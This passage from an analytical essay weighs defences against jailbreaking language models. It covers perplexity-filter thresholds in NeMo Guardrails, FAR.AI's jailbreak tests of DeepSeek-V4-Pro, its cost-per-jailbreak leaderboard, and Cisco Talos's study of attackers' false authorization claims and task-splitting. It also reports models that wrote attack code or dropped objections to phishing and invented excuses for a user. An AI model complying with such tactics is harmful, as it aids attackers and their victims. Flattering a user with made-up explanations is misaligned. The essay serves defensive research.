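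Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but only if, as in cryptography, the attack needs more than current technology can provide. A few days on graphics processors is not enough. Attacks have come to need less computation since 2023, which supports their position. Li and Liu's search for eight suffixes takes the equivalent of about 26,000 evaluations, roughly a twentieth of what Jain and colleagues budgeted, and it succeeds nearly as often when a perplexity filter is in place. A defender who relies on an attack needing too much computation can lose that protection whenever someone publishes a more efficient search program.

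The evidence on secrecy is more mixed. Google keeps the details of its detector Model Armor private, yet Nasr and colleagues broke it. But their search program received the detectors' verdicts and confidence scores after each attempt, which a commercial chatbot would not normally show users. Secrecy clearly hinders Li and Liu's attack, which needs the model's score for every possible next token. When the search was limited to the 20 most likely tokens, its first choice matched that of the full search on at most 18% of prompts. Suffixes found on open models succeeded only 5.4% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 4.0% for an agreeing phrase alone. But keeping scores and parameters secret does not hinder PAIR, which needs only the chatbot's answers.

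Jain and colleagues also thought that researchers could learn from studying weak defenses. In their view, there was nothing left to learn from simple defenses for images, but GCG's trouble with a basic perplexity filter showed how weak text optimizers were. Their argument has held up. A perplexity filter is a poor defense, but Boreiko and colleagues later used one as a common standard for comparing attacks, and found that attacks on models with strong safety training succeeded less often than earlier papers had reported.

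Both sides agree that detectors have some practical use. Nasr and colleagues found that even several detectors together didn't stop their attacks, but they grant that detectors are easy to deploy and block some "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". How useful this is depends on which attacks unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers use.

### Perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails

Perplexity filters are still available in commercial software, including NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. Geada (2026), in *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, describes the toolkit as ready for business use, with support from the software company Red Hat. This shows that the toolkit is current, but not how many of its users turn on the perplexity checks.

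NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two checks that measure perplexity with a version of GPT-2. One, for inputs of more than 20 words, scores the beginning and end of the prompt separately and rejects the prompt if either has a perplexity above 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that this catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks and wrongly flags 0.04% of other prompts. The false-positive rate is the more useful result, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 attacks, which makes the detection rate less impressive than it looks.

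The other check divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and rejects the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. It therefore flags long, fluent text, which is typical of handwritten role-play jailbreaks. It catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and wrongly flags 7.44% of the other prompts.

If a chatbot received 100,000 prompts, of which 100 were jailbreaks, the check for long, fluent text would catch about 31 of the jailbreaks and flag about 7,400 harmless prompts at these rates. The check for gibberish would flag only about 40 harmless prompts, but it would miss any jailbreak that doesn't contain gibberish. NVIDIA found that some of the false positives were mislabeled, and expects fewer problems in applications that only answer simple questions. Even so, the check for long, fluent text seems too inaccurate to block prompts by itself. The gibberish check flags so few harmless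 prompts that it can be worth having even if it rarely catches anything.

Both checks are meant for English and produce many more false positives on other languages and on computer code. They also fail open. If the chatbot can't reach the detector, it accepts the prompt without showing an error, so a company could lose the protection without noticing.

The main attraction of these checks is that they are fast and need little compute. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents them as an alternative to having a language model examine every prompt. They take about a tenth of a second on a graphics processor.

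Li and Liu suggested that a defender might catch more of their suffixes by measuring the perplexity of the suffix alone. NVIDIA's check already scores the end of the prompt separately, but its threshold is probably too high for this to help much. Most of Li and Liu's suffixes had perplexities between 18 and 42, measured with other models. Lowering the threshold that far would make the check reject a large share of ordinary prompts.

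### An old jailbreak and a new model

A ban on known prompts is among the weakest patches, but attacking a model that lacks one can be trivial. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, for the research nonprofit FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. The testers then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own service.

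| Attack | Success | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Fake safety assessment placed at the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

Someone had posted the first jailbreak on social media for use on DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. If DeepSeek had blocked it, the quickest of the three attacks would have taken 45 minutes instead of 15. The block would have been a small obstacle for anyone able to write a jailbreak, but a larger one for people who can only copy one, at least until someone posted a replacement.

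DeepSeek could still add such a block to its own service, but it can't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues warn that a published jailbreak for an open model can therefore stay useful indefinitely.

Standard tests can miss this kind of weakness because a model can resist two well-known research attacks and still fail against a prompt from social media. Ubicloud, a cloud company, scored DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, based on PAIR and GCG prompts from JailbreakBench. Ubicloud's test and the test of the social media prompt may have used different versions or settings of the model.

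### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's next study, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), tested four leading commercial models in July. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into their basic techniques and had a program recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much money an attacker using this program would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks.

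| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |

The gap between $58 and $14,000 is the best evidence for Jain and colleagues' view that costs matter. None of these models is known to be secure against every attack, but an amateur could afford to break two of them and might give up on the others. Davies reports a similar pattern in *State of Jailbreaks*. Working with leading AI companies, his team jailbroke every frontier model it tested, but dedicated engineering had made the attacks much harder.

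FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. It credits the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. This implies that many imperfect defenses can together make attacks considerably harder. But FAR.AI doesn't report in its announcement how much each layer contributed, so it's unclear whether the protection came mostly from patches or from more general safeguards.

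The prices reflect only one program, used by an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also left some attacks out of the tests. Even $14,000 would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, so Nasr and colleagues' objection still applies to the two strongest models. An attacker can also choose the model that is cheapest to jailbreak, if it is capable enough for the purpose, and pay $58 however well other companies protect theirs.

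Patches can make attacks harder only if developers learn about new jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Adversa reported its attack on Grok to xAI and got no response, which fits their complaint.

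### What real attackers typed

In August 2026, Cisco Talos analyzed attackers' records that offer a rare look at the unsophisticated people patches are supposed to stop. It reports in *Keep going bro, you've got this* that some of the attackers were skilled, but others could barely program.

Hardly any of the attackers' techniques would trigger the defenses built for known jailbreaks. Besides claiming to own the target, they often described an attack as part of a security competition or a company's bug bounty program. They split risky work across several sessions and files. One attacker saved a claim of authorization in the model's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later conversation. The operators of an automated hacking system called Hephaestus divided the work among more than a dozen agents and described each task in neutral words, so no single request looked like an attack.

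These prompts are fluent, so a perplexity filter would be unlikely to flag them. Paraphrasing would preserve a false claim of ownership, and the prompts wouldn't match a list of banned jailbreaks that have already been published. An output filter might do better, but a program for testing a website can look the same whether or not its user has permission. When attackers split a task into harmless-looking pieces, each answer may also be harmless by itself.

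The models sometimes refused, with mixed results. One attacker said he wanted to test the protection of his home network and got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object once it was clear he controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then it had written the basic program. Another attacker, after being refused, switched to a model without safety training, which did the work. In a third case, a model described a mass-email campaign as close to phishing, then withdrew its objection when the sender claimed the recipients were his former users. It also made up an explanation for evidence that contradicted him.

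Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the attackers Talos studied had exposed these records online by accident, so more careful attackers are probably missing. The records also mostly concern hacking, where security professionals make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons. Models might be less likely to accept a user's claims when the subject is a biological weapon, although the false claim of authority in FAR.AI's tests also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for that subject.

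Blocking encoded prompts and adversarial suffixes may still be useful, even though these attackers didn't use them. They may have ignored these techniques because simpler ones worked, or because existing filters had already made the published versions useless. If models began to require proof of permission, some of these attackers would probably copy jailbreaks from the internet, and patches against known prompts would then have more attacks to block.
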